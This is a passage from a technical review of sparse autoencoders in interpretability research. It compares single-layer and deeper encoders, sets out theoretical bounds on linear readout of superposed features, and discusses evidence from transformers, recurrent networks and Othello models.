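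They also tested a deeper encoder directly, in a toy problem with three features in two dimensions. The training data contained features one and two together, and features two and three together, but never one and three. With an extra encoder layer of 256 units, the SAE recovered the codes almost perfectly on the training pairs, so the extra layer closed the amortization gap for that kind of data. It did not close the gap on the missing pair, where the SAE got every code wrong by assigning each activation to one of the training pairs.

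It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The toy problem had only three possible pairs and withheld one, so memorizing the other two was an easy solution. An SAE trained on hundreds of millions of tokens encounters far more combinations and constantly has to generalize to new ones. The risk is greatest for features that rarely or never occurred together in training, which could matter to anyone using an SAE to monitor unusual behavior.

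Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran a test on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Gemma model, where the true features are unknown. They used each method's codes as input to a simple classifier on eight text datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's occupation or the sentiment of a review. With dictionaries of 16,384 latents, the average accuracies were:

| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
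|---|---|
| Codes from classical dictionary learning with FISTA | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| Codes from a TopK SAE | 94.63% |

The classifier did better with the FISTA codes than with the SAE codes on all eight datasets, and made about a fifth fewer errors. It did slightly better with the FISTA codes than with the raw activations on six of the eight. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, the SAE codes and the raw activations both scored 92.21% and the FISTA codes scored 92.38%, a difference within measurement uncertainty.

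The Gemma result shows that iterative inference is practical with a dictionary of this size and can keep more useful information than a standard SAE. It doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the FISTA method also learned its own dictionary. Running FISTA on the TopK SAE's dictionary would have shown how much of the 1.16-point gain came from inference alone.

### How an encoder shapes the dictionary

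Since better inference on a finished dictionary gains so little, the most likely reason an MLP encoder did so well on GPT-2 is that it led to a better dictionary. The dictionary learns from the encoder's codes during training, so replacing the encoder afterward can't have this effect.

Take one latent, with values z, and let r again be the part of each activation that the other latents leave unexplained. If the values of z are fixed, the unit direction d that minimizes the average of ‖r − zd‖² points along the average of z·r. Suppose that the latent is meant to represent feature A. On 70% of the inputs where it fires, A is present and r is d_A. On the other 30%, A is absent, and r is the perpendicular direction d_B of another feature. If z is 1 each time, the best direction is proportional to

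0.7d_A + 0.3d_B

This direction is about 23 degrees from d_A and has an overlap of 0.39 with d_B. If only 10% of firings were false alarms, the angle would be about 6 degrees. An encoder that makes fewer mistakes therefore helps the dictionary learn more accurate directions. Once training has ended, even perfect inference must use the tilted direction.

Training reduces the loss for the codes the encoder produces, which may be worse than the best codes available. Training with a single-layer encoder therefore favors dictionaries that are easy to read in one step, even if another dictionary would allow a better reconstruction. A defender of weak encoders would consider this an advantage, but it also makes a standard SAE's dictionary a poor test of the benefits of a stronger encoder.

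O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic experiments support this explanation, since the MLP's main advantage when nothing was known in advance was in the directions it learned. The researchers also measured how much the learned directions overlapped when the number of latents didn't match the number of true features. Some of the standard SAE's directions were nearly identical, with overlaps close to 1, while the MLP's largest overlaps were often nearer 0.5. This evidence is weaker because the overlaps shrank when the researchers fixed the lengths of the directions during training, as they did on GPT-2.

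On Gemma 2 9B, better inference with a fixed dictionary removed 3 to 5% of the unexplained variance. On GPT-2 Small, training with an MLP encoder removed about 10% of the error and used fewer latents. The larger reduction on GPT-2 Small could come from the dictionary, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only suggestive.

Better directions could also have raised the interpretability scores without changing which text the latents fired on. GPT-4o based its explanations partly on the list of tokens that each latent promotes, and that list depends only on the latent's dictionary direction. A cleaner direction would give a more informative list, and so perhaps a better explanation.

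An experiment could settle this with fairly little compute. Researchers could train one dictionary with a single-layer encoder and another with an MLP, freeze both dictionaries, and then train a new encoder of each type on each one. If the single-layer encoder did almost as well as the MLP on the MLP-trained dictionary, the hidden layer would be needed only during training, and researchers could then discard it and keep an encoder that is easy to trace through the model's weights. If the single-layer encoder did much worse, the advantage of the MLP-trained dictionary would depend on having a nonlinear encoder.

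Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a language model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of a plain MLP encoder with a single-layer encoder on any language model larger than GPT-2 Small either. Recent work on larger models has mostly tried other kinds of stronger inference, such as the FISTA codes on Gemma-2-2B. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* gives one reason for this choice. In earlier work on sparse coding, researchers needed a specialized recurrent encoder to learn the correct codes well, even when they supplied those codes as training examples. A plain MLP may therefore not be the best way to add depth. The evidence for its large gain in interpretability also still comes from one experiment with one small model.

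## How much a linear reader misses

Feature four has its own direction, but no linear reader can recover it. This single example doesn't show how common such features are. If a linear reader misses only a few features in a real network, the choice between a single-layer and a deeper encoder matters little, whichever definition of a feature one uses. The known bounds differ greatly depending on whether the reader must succeed on every combination of active features or only on nearly all of them.

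### Two vectors for each feature

In the terms of Garg and colleagues, feature i has a representation vector dᵢ, which it adds to the activation, and a probe vector bᵢ, which a linear reader uses to get the weight back. The reading is

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·dᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·dⱼ)

An accurate reading requires bᵢ·dᵢ to be close to 1 and the sum to be close to 0. The product bᵢ·dⱼ is how much feature j interferes with the reading of feature i. For m features in n dimensions, these products form an m-by-m matrix of rank at most n, so some interference is unavoidable once m is larger than n, as in O'Neill and colleagues' proof.

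Other features interfere with a linear reading only through the products of their representation vectors with the probe vector, which is why a reader could separate the overlapping "cat" and "happy" features. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one long vector to every representation vector and another long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. All the representation vectors then point in almost the same direction, but the readings stay accurate. Overlap between dictionary directions therefore does not show that a linear reader will fail.

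### Why every combination costs about k² dimensions

Suppose that at most k of the m features are active, with weights between −1 and 1, and that the reader must recover every weight to within ε on every such input.

A nonlinear reader needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions when k of m features are active. With suitable directions, it can recover the code exactly by choosing, among all the codes that reproduce the activation, the one whose weights have the smallest total size. The quantity k log(m/k) is close to the amount of information needed to identify the active features. With a million features and 100 active, there are about 10⁴⁴² possible sets, so identifying one takes 1,468 bits.

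A linear reader needs more dimensions because it can't subtract the interference between features. In the worst case, the interference from all k active features adds up, so each may contribute only about ε/k if the total error is to stay below ε. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is below ε/k once n exceeds k²/ε². The overlap also has to be small for every pair of the m features, which adds a factor of log m. For a fixed ε, random directions therefore suffice if n is on the order of k² log m.

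Garg and colleagues also prove that no cleverer choice of vectors can do much better. For example, take a million features, 20 of them active, and an error of 0.5. Call an interference strong if it is larger than 0.5/20 = 0.025. The proof has three steps:

1. A table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. If n is too small, every group of about 12,300 features therefore contains a pair with strong interference.
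2. If every group of that size contains such a pair, there must be a great many such pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, gives the number, and it follows that some feature has at least 40 strong interferers.
3. At least 20 of those 40 push in the same direction. When they are active together, they shift the reading by more than 20 × 0.025 = 0.5.

The resulting lower bound is on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which is nearly quadratic in k.

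For the same reason, adding a bias and an increasing activation function barely helps. Such a function preserves order, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from those without it, a threshold on the linear reading separates them too. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for such thresholds when features are either on or off. Single-layer ReLU and JumpReLU encoders are therefore subject to the linear limit, while TopK again needs separate treatment.

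### A million features, a hundred active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply the two formulas to a case with a million features, 100 of them active. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which is plenty for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

The calculation sets the unknown constants to one. For the nonlinear reader this isn't a serious problem, since 4,096 dimensions would be enough even if the constant were four. The linear figure is shakier. The theorem requires ε to be larger than √5·k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 in this case, and an error that large is useless for weights between −1 and 1. The figure of 20,000 therefore extrapolates the formula beyond the range of the proof. (With 20 active features, the condition is only that ε exceed 0.20.)

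A cruder argument works for any k and has explicit constants. Scale each probe vector so that bᵢ·dᵢ is 1. Because the table has rank at most n, the squared interferences in a feature's row sum to at least m/n − 1 on average. With 4,096 dimensions that is 243, or a typical interference of 1/64 from each of the other features. A hundred of these with the same sign shift the reading by 1.56, more than the 1 that the feature itself contributes. Spreading the interference unevenly would make the worst hundred larger. Bringing the shift below 0.5 takes about 38,000 dimensions.

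If features are either on or off and the reader only has to detect them, the same argument gives about 9,700 dimensions. A threshold may therefore reduce the number of dimensions needed by a factor of four, but that number still grows with k², and 4,096 dimensions are still too few. So Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion holds as long as the reader must handle every combination of features.

### Allowing rare failures

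Most of the 10⁴⁴² combinations will never occur, and in most of those that do, the interferences will partly cancel. Shi and colleagues note that average accuracy can therefore behave differently from the worst case. Vompa works out the difference with a proof that fixes a set of k active features, draws all the directions at random, and reads each feature along its own direction.

Each active feature contributes interference with mean zero and variance at most 1/n. The contributions partly cancel, so their sum has a variance of at most k/n and a typical size of √(k/n), where the worst case gives k/√n. The probability that one reading is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−nε²/2k). Adding this up over all m features and requiring the total to be at most δ gives, without noise,

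n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k, the number of active features. For a million features, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound is about 15,300 dimensions when k = 100 and 3,100 when k = 20.

| Requirement, for a million features | 20 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear reader, all combinations, constant set to one | 220 | 920 |
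| Linear reader, all combinations, constant set to one | 1,400 | 20,000 |
| Linear reader, all combinations, error 0.5: at least | 1,600 | 38,000 |
| Linear reader, all combinations, error 0.5: enough with random directions | 88,000 | 2.2 million |
| Linear reader, one given combination, error 0.5, 99% success: enough with random directions | 3,100 | 15,300 |

The fourth row comes from the explicit constants in Garg and colleagues' construction. With 100 active features, the construction requires more dimensions than there are features, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer. The gap between the third and fourth rows shows how loose the worst-case bounds still are.

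Vompa's guarantee averages over random dictionaries of directions, whereas a trained network has only one dictionary. The average still limits how many individual dictionaries can fail often. If the average failure rate is at most 1%, then at least 90% of random dictionaries fail on at most 10% of the combinations they encounter, as long as the combinations don't depend on the dictionary.

Vompa also tested the theory in simulations with 64 to 512 dimensions, up to 4,096 features and up to 24 active at once, running 40,000 trials for each setting. Treating the interference as Gaussian noise predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. A 2017 study of random codes, *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, similarly found that retrieval accuracy depends on the ratio of dimensions to items when many items are superposed.

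Whether a linear reader is good enough depends mainly on how many features are active at once and how much error is acceptable. With 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's condition holds for up to 26 active features if errors of up to 0.5 are allowed, but only for up to six if errors must stay below 0.25. The total number of features matters much less, since a billion would need only 36% more dimensions than a million.

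### How many features it would get wrong

Vompa's condition is still strict, because a single bad reading among a million counts as a failure. The number of features the reader gets wrong is often more useful. The Gaussian approximation estimates this number for 4,096 dimensions, random directions and 100 active features, each with a weight of 1.

The interference then has a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the reader counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, it raises about 690 false alarms per activation, or seven for every feature present. With a cutoff of 0.75, the reader raises about one false alarm and misses about five of the 100 features present. The best cutoff is well above 0.5 because absent features outnumber present ones by 10,000 to one.

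A single-layer encoder can learn such a cutoff through its bias. In this idealized case it would recover 95% of the active features, even though 4,096 dimensions is far below both the worst-case requirement and Vompa's. A weaker feature, with a weight of 0.5, would pass the cutoff only about 5% of the time, and lowering the cutoff would bring back the false alarms.

The same estimate is less favorable to a linear reader in O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 Small experiment, where the activations had 768 dimensions and the standard SAE used about 36 of its 16,896 latents at a time. With random directions and equal weights, a cutoff of 0.75 would miss about four of the 36 active features and wrongly report four or five inactive ones. By the earlier estimate, nonlinear recovery needs only about 220 dimensions, so a stronger encoder could in principle correct most of these mistakes. The MLP encoder's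 better results on that model fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for it because GPT-2 Small's directions are not random and its weights are not equal.

### Directions that are not random

The directions that SAEs learn look random overall but not within groups of related latents. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) sampled 1,000 latents at random from one layer of a language model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.0007 between their dictionary directions. For latents that responded to informal language in several languages, the average was 0.065. If eight such latents were each active with a weight of 1, they would add about 0.52 to a linear reading along the direction of a ninth, inactive latent.

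A better probe vector can avoid much of this, as Garg and colleagues' construction suggests. If all the overlap comes from one component that the whole group shares, a probe perpendicular to that component removes the interference within the group. The probe has to be slightly longer to compensate, which increases the squared interference from features outside the group by a factor of 1/(1 − c), where c is the similarity between features in the group.

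*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a larger value of c. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, 22 latents for words beginning with "a" followed by particular letters had directions with a median similarity of 0.144. Removing a shared component of that size would increase the other interference by about 17%. In a second SAE, with 131,072 latents and twice as many active at once, the median was only 0.008. The overlap therefore depends partly on the SAE and isn't purely a property of the model.

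Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured how much interference remains when every probe vector is the best possible. For each of 40 released matrices, 24 from SAE decoders and 16 from the MLP layers of a language model, they compared the average squared interference with the lowest value possible for that number of features and dimensions. The released matrices were between 0.6% and 20% above this minimum, while random directions came within 0.05% of it.

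If interferences add up like random noise, 20% more squared interference requires only about 20% more dimensions, so the assumption of random directions is roughly right on average. It is less accurate for the worst-placed features. In each of the 40 matrices, once enough features could be active together, there was certain to be a feature that no linear reader with a threshold could read correctly in every combination. That number ranged from 13 to 45 across the matrices, which was 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions. This result again concerns the worst combination for one feature. It doesn't show how often such a combination occurs, and the feature could even be a dead latent.

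SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy of one of the models had much less of this excess at all ten layers tested. Borobia and colleagues infer that the excess comes from what the model learned rather than from SAE training itself, though they compared only one pair of models.

They also give an exact test for an on-or-off feature in a known dictionary. They write the feature's direction as a weighted sum of the other directions, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. P is the total of the positive coefficients and N is the total size of the negative ones, and they choose the sum that makes the larger of P and 1 + N as small as possible. A threshold can detect the feature with up to s features active exactly when that smallest value is greater than s. For feature four, d₄ = 0.577(e₁ + e₂ + e₃), so P is 1.73, N is 0 and the value is 1.73. A threshold therefore works when only one feature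 can be active but fails when two can, as proved earlier.

Borobia and colleagues applied this test to their own small networks, which had 50 to 400 dimensions and twice as many features. For random directions, the value for the worst feature grew almost exactly as the square root of the number of dimensions, as expected if the number of dimensions required grows with k². With 400 dimensions, the worst feature was readable with up to eight active features when the directions were random, and up to ten when they were trained with a loss based on the fourth power of the error. When they were trained with squared error, it was readable only if no other feature was active.

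### Unequal weights and leftover activity

The calculations above also assume that weights are at most 1 and of similar size. Vompa found that language-model activations contain a few very large coefficients. The variance of the interference is the sum of the squared weights divided by n, so one feature with a weight of 10 contributes as much as 100 features with a weight of 1. Adding it to 99 ordinary features would double the number of dimensions needed to read any of them with the same error. A nonlinear reader can find the large feature first and subtract it. Vompa thinks this is why a matching pursuit SAE, which works this way, preserved a language model's predictions better than Vompa's own SAE, which adjusts its latents jointly.

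Real activations also contain a part that no known features explain. This part was about a fifth or more of the variance in the Gemma experiments of Engels and colleagues. If it is spread evenly over all directions and makes up a fifth of the activation's squared length, it increases the interference variance by about a quarter, which is less of a problem than the large weights.

### When interference helps

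Features in text are correlated, which can make them easier to read. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on Wikipedia passages, each represented as a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. The autoencoders compressed each list into a much shorter vector, then rebuilt the list with a linear map, a bias and a ReLU.

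The networks often gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas". This is useful when both words are in the passage, as they often are. For instance, "Christmas" might contribute only 0.6 to its own reading, while "December" and other seasonal words supply the remaining 0.4. If those words appear without "Christmas", the bias and the ReLU can remove the 0.4. In 81% of passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word more accurately than when it was given the word alone.

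In the ideal case, all the feature weights vary along at most n independent directions, so a linear reader with a bias can recover every weight exactly, however many features are active. The bounds of Garg and colleagues do not rule this out, because they also cover combinations that never occur in such data. Real text only partly fits this ideal.

Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if its direction overlaps with others but a linear reader can still recover its value to a chosen accuracy. If only a nonlinear reader can recover it, the superposition is nonlinear. The months of the year were linearly superposed, and a linear reader explained 98% of their variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, with the cutoff set at half the variance, a linear reader could recover the 522 most frequent words, and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition.

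By that count, almost nine in ten of the recoverable words need a nonlinear reader. The reader in these networks is a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, which is what a single-layer SAE encoder computes, so "nonlinear superposition" in this sense is not an argument for a deeper encoder. Measuring how many words only a deeper encoder could read would require comparing the network's own decoder with a stronger one.

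Using correlations can also cause errors, because the reader is partly guessing from context. It may miss "Christmas" in a passage about July, or report "Christmas" in a passage that is full of seasonal words but never mentions it. Vompa makes the same point with "Christmas in July". A deeper encoder trained on the same text can learn to guess in the same way.

### How many features are active?

The number of features active at once matters most in these calculations, and it is also the hardest to measure. The number of active latents in an SAE is a poor guide, because researchers largely set it themselves, through the sparsity penalty or the k in TopK, and because it leaves out any feature the SAE has no latent for.

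The count also depends on what one accepts as a feature. In the earlier image model example, a picture of a giraffe contains one active feature if "giraffe" is a feature, and 50 if each measurement is a feature. With 4,096 dimensions, random directions, a million features and an error of 0.5, Vompa's limit is 26 active features, so only the first description is within it.

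## How the later layers of a transformer read features

The limits on linear readers constrain a language model only if the model reads its own activations linearly. Each of its operations reads them almost linearly, but the model applies many operations in a row, and even one operation can do slightly more than a single-layer encoder.

### From the residual stream into the next layer

In a transformer, the activation x at one position is the current value of the residual stream. Every layer normalizes x before reading it. The usual method in current models, RMSNorm, rescales x to a fixed length:

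x̂ = √n · x / ‖x‖

The normalization then multiplies each of the n coordinates by a learned constant. Each attention head applies three linear maps to the result, which produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key sets how strongly the head connects the two, and the head sums the values weighted by these strengths. The MLP neurons then read the residual stream through a second normalization. In GPT-2, each neuron takes one linear reading of this normalized input and applies a smooth version of a ReLU. The attention heads and the MLP both add their outputs to the residual stream, which also carries x forward.

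Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write out these readings for single SAE latents. If an active latent has direction dᵢ, a head with query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K receives dᵢW_Q in its query and dᵢW_K in its key (after normalization). The query part changes what the position looks for, and the key part changes how strongly later positions attend to it. The attention score between two positions is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position, of

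zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢW_Q)·(dⱼW_K)

With 36 active latents at each position, as in the standard SAE on GPT-2 Small, the sum has 1,296 terms, one for each pair of latents. A head that uses only one of these pairs must work despite interference from all the others.

So one step of the model is roughly a set of linear readings followed by a nonlinearity, like a single-layer encoder. Normalization makes the model's step a little stronger. In the three-dimensional example, no single threshold neuron could detect feature four, but that proof assumed the neuron reads x directly. The table shows what happens if the activation is first scaled to length one.

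| Activation | Feature four | Reading along d₄ | Reading along d₄ after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | absent | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| e₁ + e₂ | absent | 1.155 | 0.816 |
| d₄ | present | 1 | 1 |
| e₁ + d₄ | present | 1.577 | 0.888 |

If weights are 0 or 1, a cutoff of 0.85 now gives the right answer every time. Dividing by the length of x probably helps a real model much less. When dozens of features are active, one or two of them hardly change that length, so the model is dividing by a nearly constant number, which leaves an ordinary linear reading.

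Gating matters more. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe the neurons of a recent Qwen model, which multiply two linear readings after applying a ReLU-like function to one of them. A neuron of this kind can also detect feature four. With an exact ReLU and suitable constants, it could compute

ReLU(x₃ − 0.3) · (x₁ + x₂ − 1.07)

The first factor is zero for e₁ + e₂, and the second is negative for e₁ + e₃ and e₂ + e₃. The product is positive exactly when feature four is present, though the margin is thin. When the first factor is nonzero, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 without feature four and at least 1.155 with it. Garg and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers increasing functions of one linear reading, not products of two. A single-layer ReLU encoder is therefore less able to read features than one MLP layer in many current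 models.

Several layers together can read features that one layer can't, because x stays in the residual stream and a layer can write a partial result for later layers to finish. This works best if directions keep their meaning from layer to layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether they do by moving the outputs of neurons to other layers, and found that an output means roughly the same thing across most layers.

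### Transformers that run sparse inference

A stack of layers could in principle run an iterative algorithm, one round per layer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, construct a transformer that does this. Its prompt contains n examples, each with a vector aᵢ and a number yᵢ = aᵢ·β. The vector β has d entries, only S of them non-zero. It is the same for every example, but the model isn't given it. The model has to predict the number for a new vector, which it can do by working out β.

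Let A be the matrix whose rows are the example vectors. Each layer of the construction updates an estimate of β by

β ← shrink(β − M Aᵀ(Aβ − y) / (2n + 1))

The term Aβ − y is the current prediction error on the examples, and M is a learned matrix. "Shrink" moves every entry towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. This update is ISTA with learned parameters. Attention computes the expression inside the brackets, because it can compare the estimate with the examples at other positions, and the MLP applies the shrink step. With enough examples, the bound on the error falls by a constant factor with each layer.

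Liu and colleagues also trained two 12-layer transformers on such prompts, with three non-zero entries out of 20 and ten examples. Both predicted the missing number better than 12 rounds of ISTA or FISTA. When the non-zero entries could fall only among the first ten, the transformers did much better still, apparently because they had learned this restriction. (With ten examples and ten unknowns, ordinary linear equations determine β, so this version no longer needs sparse recovery.)

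Vompa infers that language models can use features in denser superposition than a standard SAE can read. The construction shows that a transformer is not limited to reading features linearly, but it would take several more steps to show that a language model decodes its own activations.

The construction supplies the dictionary, A, in the prompt, spread over many positions, and attention collects it. A model decoding its own activation would instead need the dictionary in its weights and would have to do most of the computation at one position.

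The code also takes up a lot of room. The smaller transformer used 20 of its 42 dimensions to hold the estimate of β, one for each entry. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 16,896 latents, which couldn't each have their own coordinate in a space of 768 dimensions. Shrinking uses four ReLU neurons per entry, two to erase the old value and two to write the new one, so doing it for every latent would take about 67,600 neurons. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072. A model could decode a few important features this way, or share neurons between features, but it couldn't copy the construction for all of them. In a related theoretical result, Shi and colleagues report that for some families of sparse logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

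The theorem is also weaker than it may look. The number of examples it requires is

8(4S − 2)²(log d + log S − log δ) / c

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and c is an unspecified constant. This grows with S², just like the number of dimensions that a linear reader needs if it must handle every combination. For S = 3, d = 20 and δ = 0.01, it is about 7,000 divided by c. But 20 examples are enough to find β with ordinary linear equations, so unless c is very large, the guarantee at this size applies only where nothing is compressed. The experiments are better evidence on compression. They measured only how well the transformers predicted, though, which leaves open whether the trained networks used anything like this algorithm.

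Vompa calls the connection to the mechanics of language models "speculative", which seems right. Vompa's experiment with Qwen3-4B had mixed results. If the model relied heavily on features that only repeated refinement can find, then SAEs with more rounds of refinement should preserve its predictions better. Replacing the activations with a TopK SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100. Four rounds of refinement reduced this increase only to 0.098, and 16 rounds raised it to 0.132. A matching pursuit SAE reduced it to 0.041, a large improvement that may come mainly from handling a few very large coefficients well. On an image model, CLIP, eight rounds more than halved the increase in loss, from 0.056 to 0.023.

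### Days of the week on a circle

Trained networks provide more useful evidence than constructed examples, and the best-known case involves circular features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) extends the definition of a feature to cover features that need several dimensions. It uses SAEs to search for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and finds that both models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and likewise the months of the year. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

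A circle is no obstacle to a linear reader with a threshold. On a perfect circle of radius one, the reading along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other days. A neuron with a cutoff of 0.8 therefore picks out Monday, and seven such neurons can read seven days from two dimensions. (Without the threshold, the best linear estimate of "it is Monday" can be wrong by 0.40.) Adding days does need a nonlinear step, since

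cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

contains products of readings, but attention and gated neurons both compute products. The circle therefore challenges the idea that every feature has a single direction. It doesn't show that the model reads anything that a single layer can't.

It is also uncertain how much models use the circle, since it can exist in the activations without taking part in the calculation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition.

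Gupta and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence of how later layers respond to the circle. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. At layer 28, the model's state hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer. When they made the same movement at layer 28, close to the output, the model's predictions changed more smoothly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also found smooth changes when they steered Llama-3.1-8B from one day's average to the next.

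This looks like a nonlinear reading that builds up over many layers, as if each layer moved the activation a little closer to the nearest day. It is good evidence against treating the rest of the network as one linear map. But it isn't evidence that depth recovers something otherwise unreadable, because one threshold can already tell the days apart. Part of the pattern comes from the output tokens for weekdays, since it weakened but didn't disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens from the measurement. They add that researchers don't yet understand well why models respond so little to small changes near natural activations.

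The same experiments give a clear example of a property that can be read from the activations but that the model does not seem to use. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation slightly towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues also found the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The model instead reads the time of day from outside the circle's plane, where equally large movements along one direction made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours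 later.

In ordinary text, a reader also has to deal with context. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts of 16 tokens ending in a day of the week. Within the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were spread over a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart, so a reader that used only this plane would often confuse the days. Most of the spread was a shift that the preceding words applied to all seven days alike, and removing it reduced the spread to 0.23. A linear reader could correct for the shift if the context also shows up along other directions. Otherwise, the correction would take a further step.

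### Tokens stored by size

The clearest example of a trained network with a code that no linear reader can decode comes from a much smaller model. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a single state vector, to memorize a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, stored a token's position in the size of its contribution to that vector instead of its direction. Csordás and colleagues compare this to the layers of an onion.

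A simplified version with two tokens, A and B, shows why a linear reader fails. The tokens have perpendicular directions, d_A and d_B, and the state is the first token's direction plus 0.1 times the second's.

| Sequence | Reading along d_A | Reading along d_B | Is the second token B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 | 0 | no |
| A, B | 1 | 0.1 | yes |
| B, A | 0.1 | 1 | no |
| B, B | 0 | 1.1 | yes |

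The two readings always add up to 1.1, so all four states lie on a straight line. Any linear reading steadily rises, steadily falls or stays constant along that line, but the answers go no, yes, no, yes. No threshold on a linear reading can produce this pattern. A reader with more steps can identify the first token from the larger reading, then subtract that token to leave the second. Matching pursuit works the same way, and a recurrent network can do one subtraction for each token it repeats.

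So networks can learn to use codes that take several steps to read. A deeper SAE encoder may not help with this particular code, though. "The first token is B" and "the second token is B" are encoded in the same direction and differ only in magnitude, so giving them separate latents doesn't improve reconstruction when the SAE's decoder is linear.

Larger GRUs, with 128, 512 or 1,024 dimensions, stored each position in its own linear subspace, though Csordás and colleagues found that these representations were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. The small networks seem to have used the nonlinear code because they had too few dimensions. Language models have thousands of dimensions but also far more to store, so it isn't clear whether they resemble the small GRUs or the larger ones. The usual experiments might also miss an onion representation because, as Csordás and colleagues point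 out, researchers typically intervene only on linear representations.

### The Othello board

A third case looked nonlinear at first but turned out to be linear. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, while the best probe with a hidden layer misclassified fewer than 2%. The network therefore seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form.

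In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. With this change, linear probes could read the board almost perfectly, and adding the probes' directions to the activation changed the network's predicted moves accordingly.

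A little algebra explains both results. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 otherwise. The disc is black when the product s·t is 1 and white when it is −1. If all four combinations are equally common, the product has zero correlation with s and with t, so any linear combination of s and t is also uncorrelated with the colour. A probe that could tell only whether a square was occupied, and guessed the colour, would get about a quarter of the squares wrong over a whole game, which is close to the linear probes' error rate. The stronger probes succeeded because a hidden layer can compute the product.

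The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so the network needs to represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and has little use for its colour. The strong probe had calculated the colour, and its success was a sign that the researchers were probing for the wrong variable.

A sceptic could say the same about feature four. Its activations have three coordinates, and a linear reader can recover all three exactly. The sceptic could call these coordinates the features and describe d₄ as all three active together. This description is less sparse, since one active feature becomes three, but it makes everything readable in one step. We can't choose between the two descriptions using mathematics or reconstruction error alone. The choice depends on whether later layers respond to the three coordinates separately or to the smallest of them.

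### Evidence from the weights

The next layer's linear maps are known, so researchers can check directly which latents they respond to. Liu and Deng did this for released SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. One of their tests multiplies a latent's dictionary direction by the model's output matrix and checks whether the tokens the latent promotes form a coherent group. About a quarter of latents passed in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last.

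Liu and Deng then took latents that had passed the test and removed them one at a time, each on the text that activated it most strongly. As a control, they removed a latent that had failed the test but fired at the same position with a contribution of equal length. The latent that had passed had the larger effect on its main token in 88–100% of pairs. The median change in that token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. So for these latents, a linear calculation from the weights predicts a real effect on the output.

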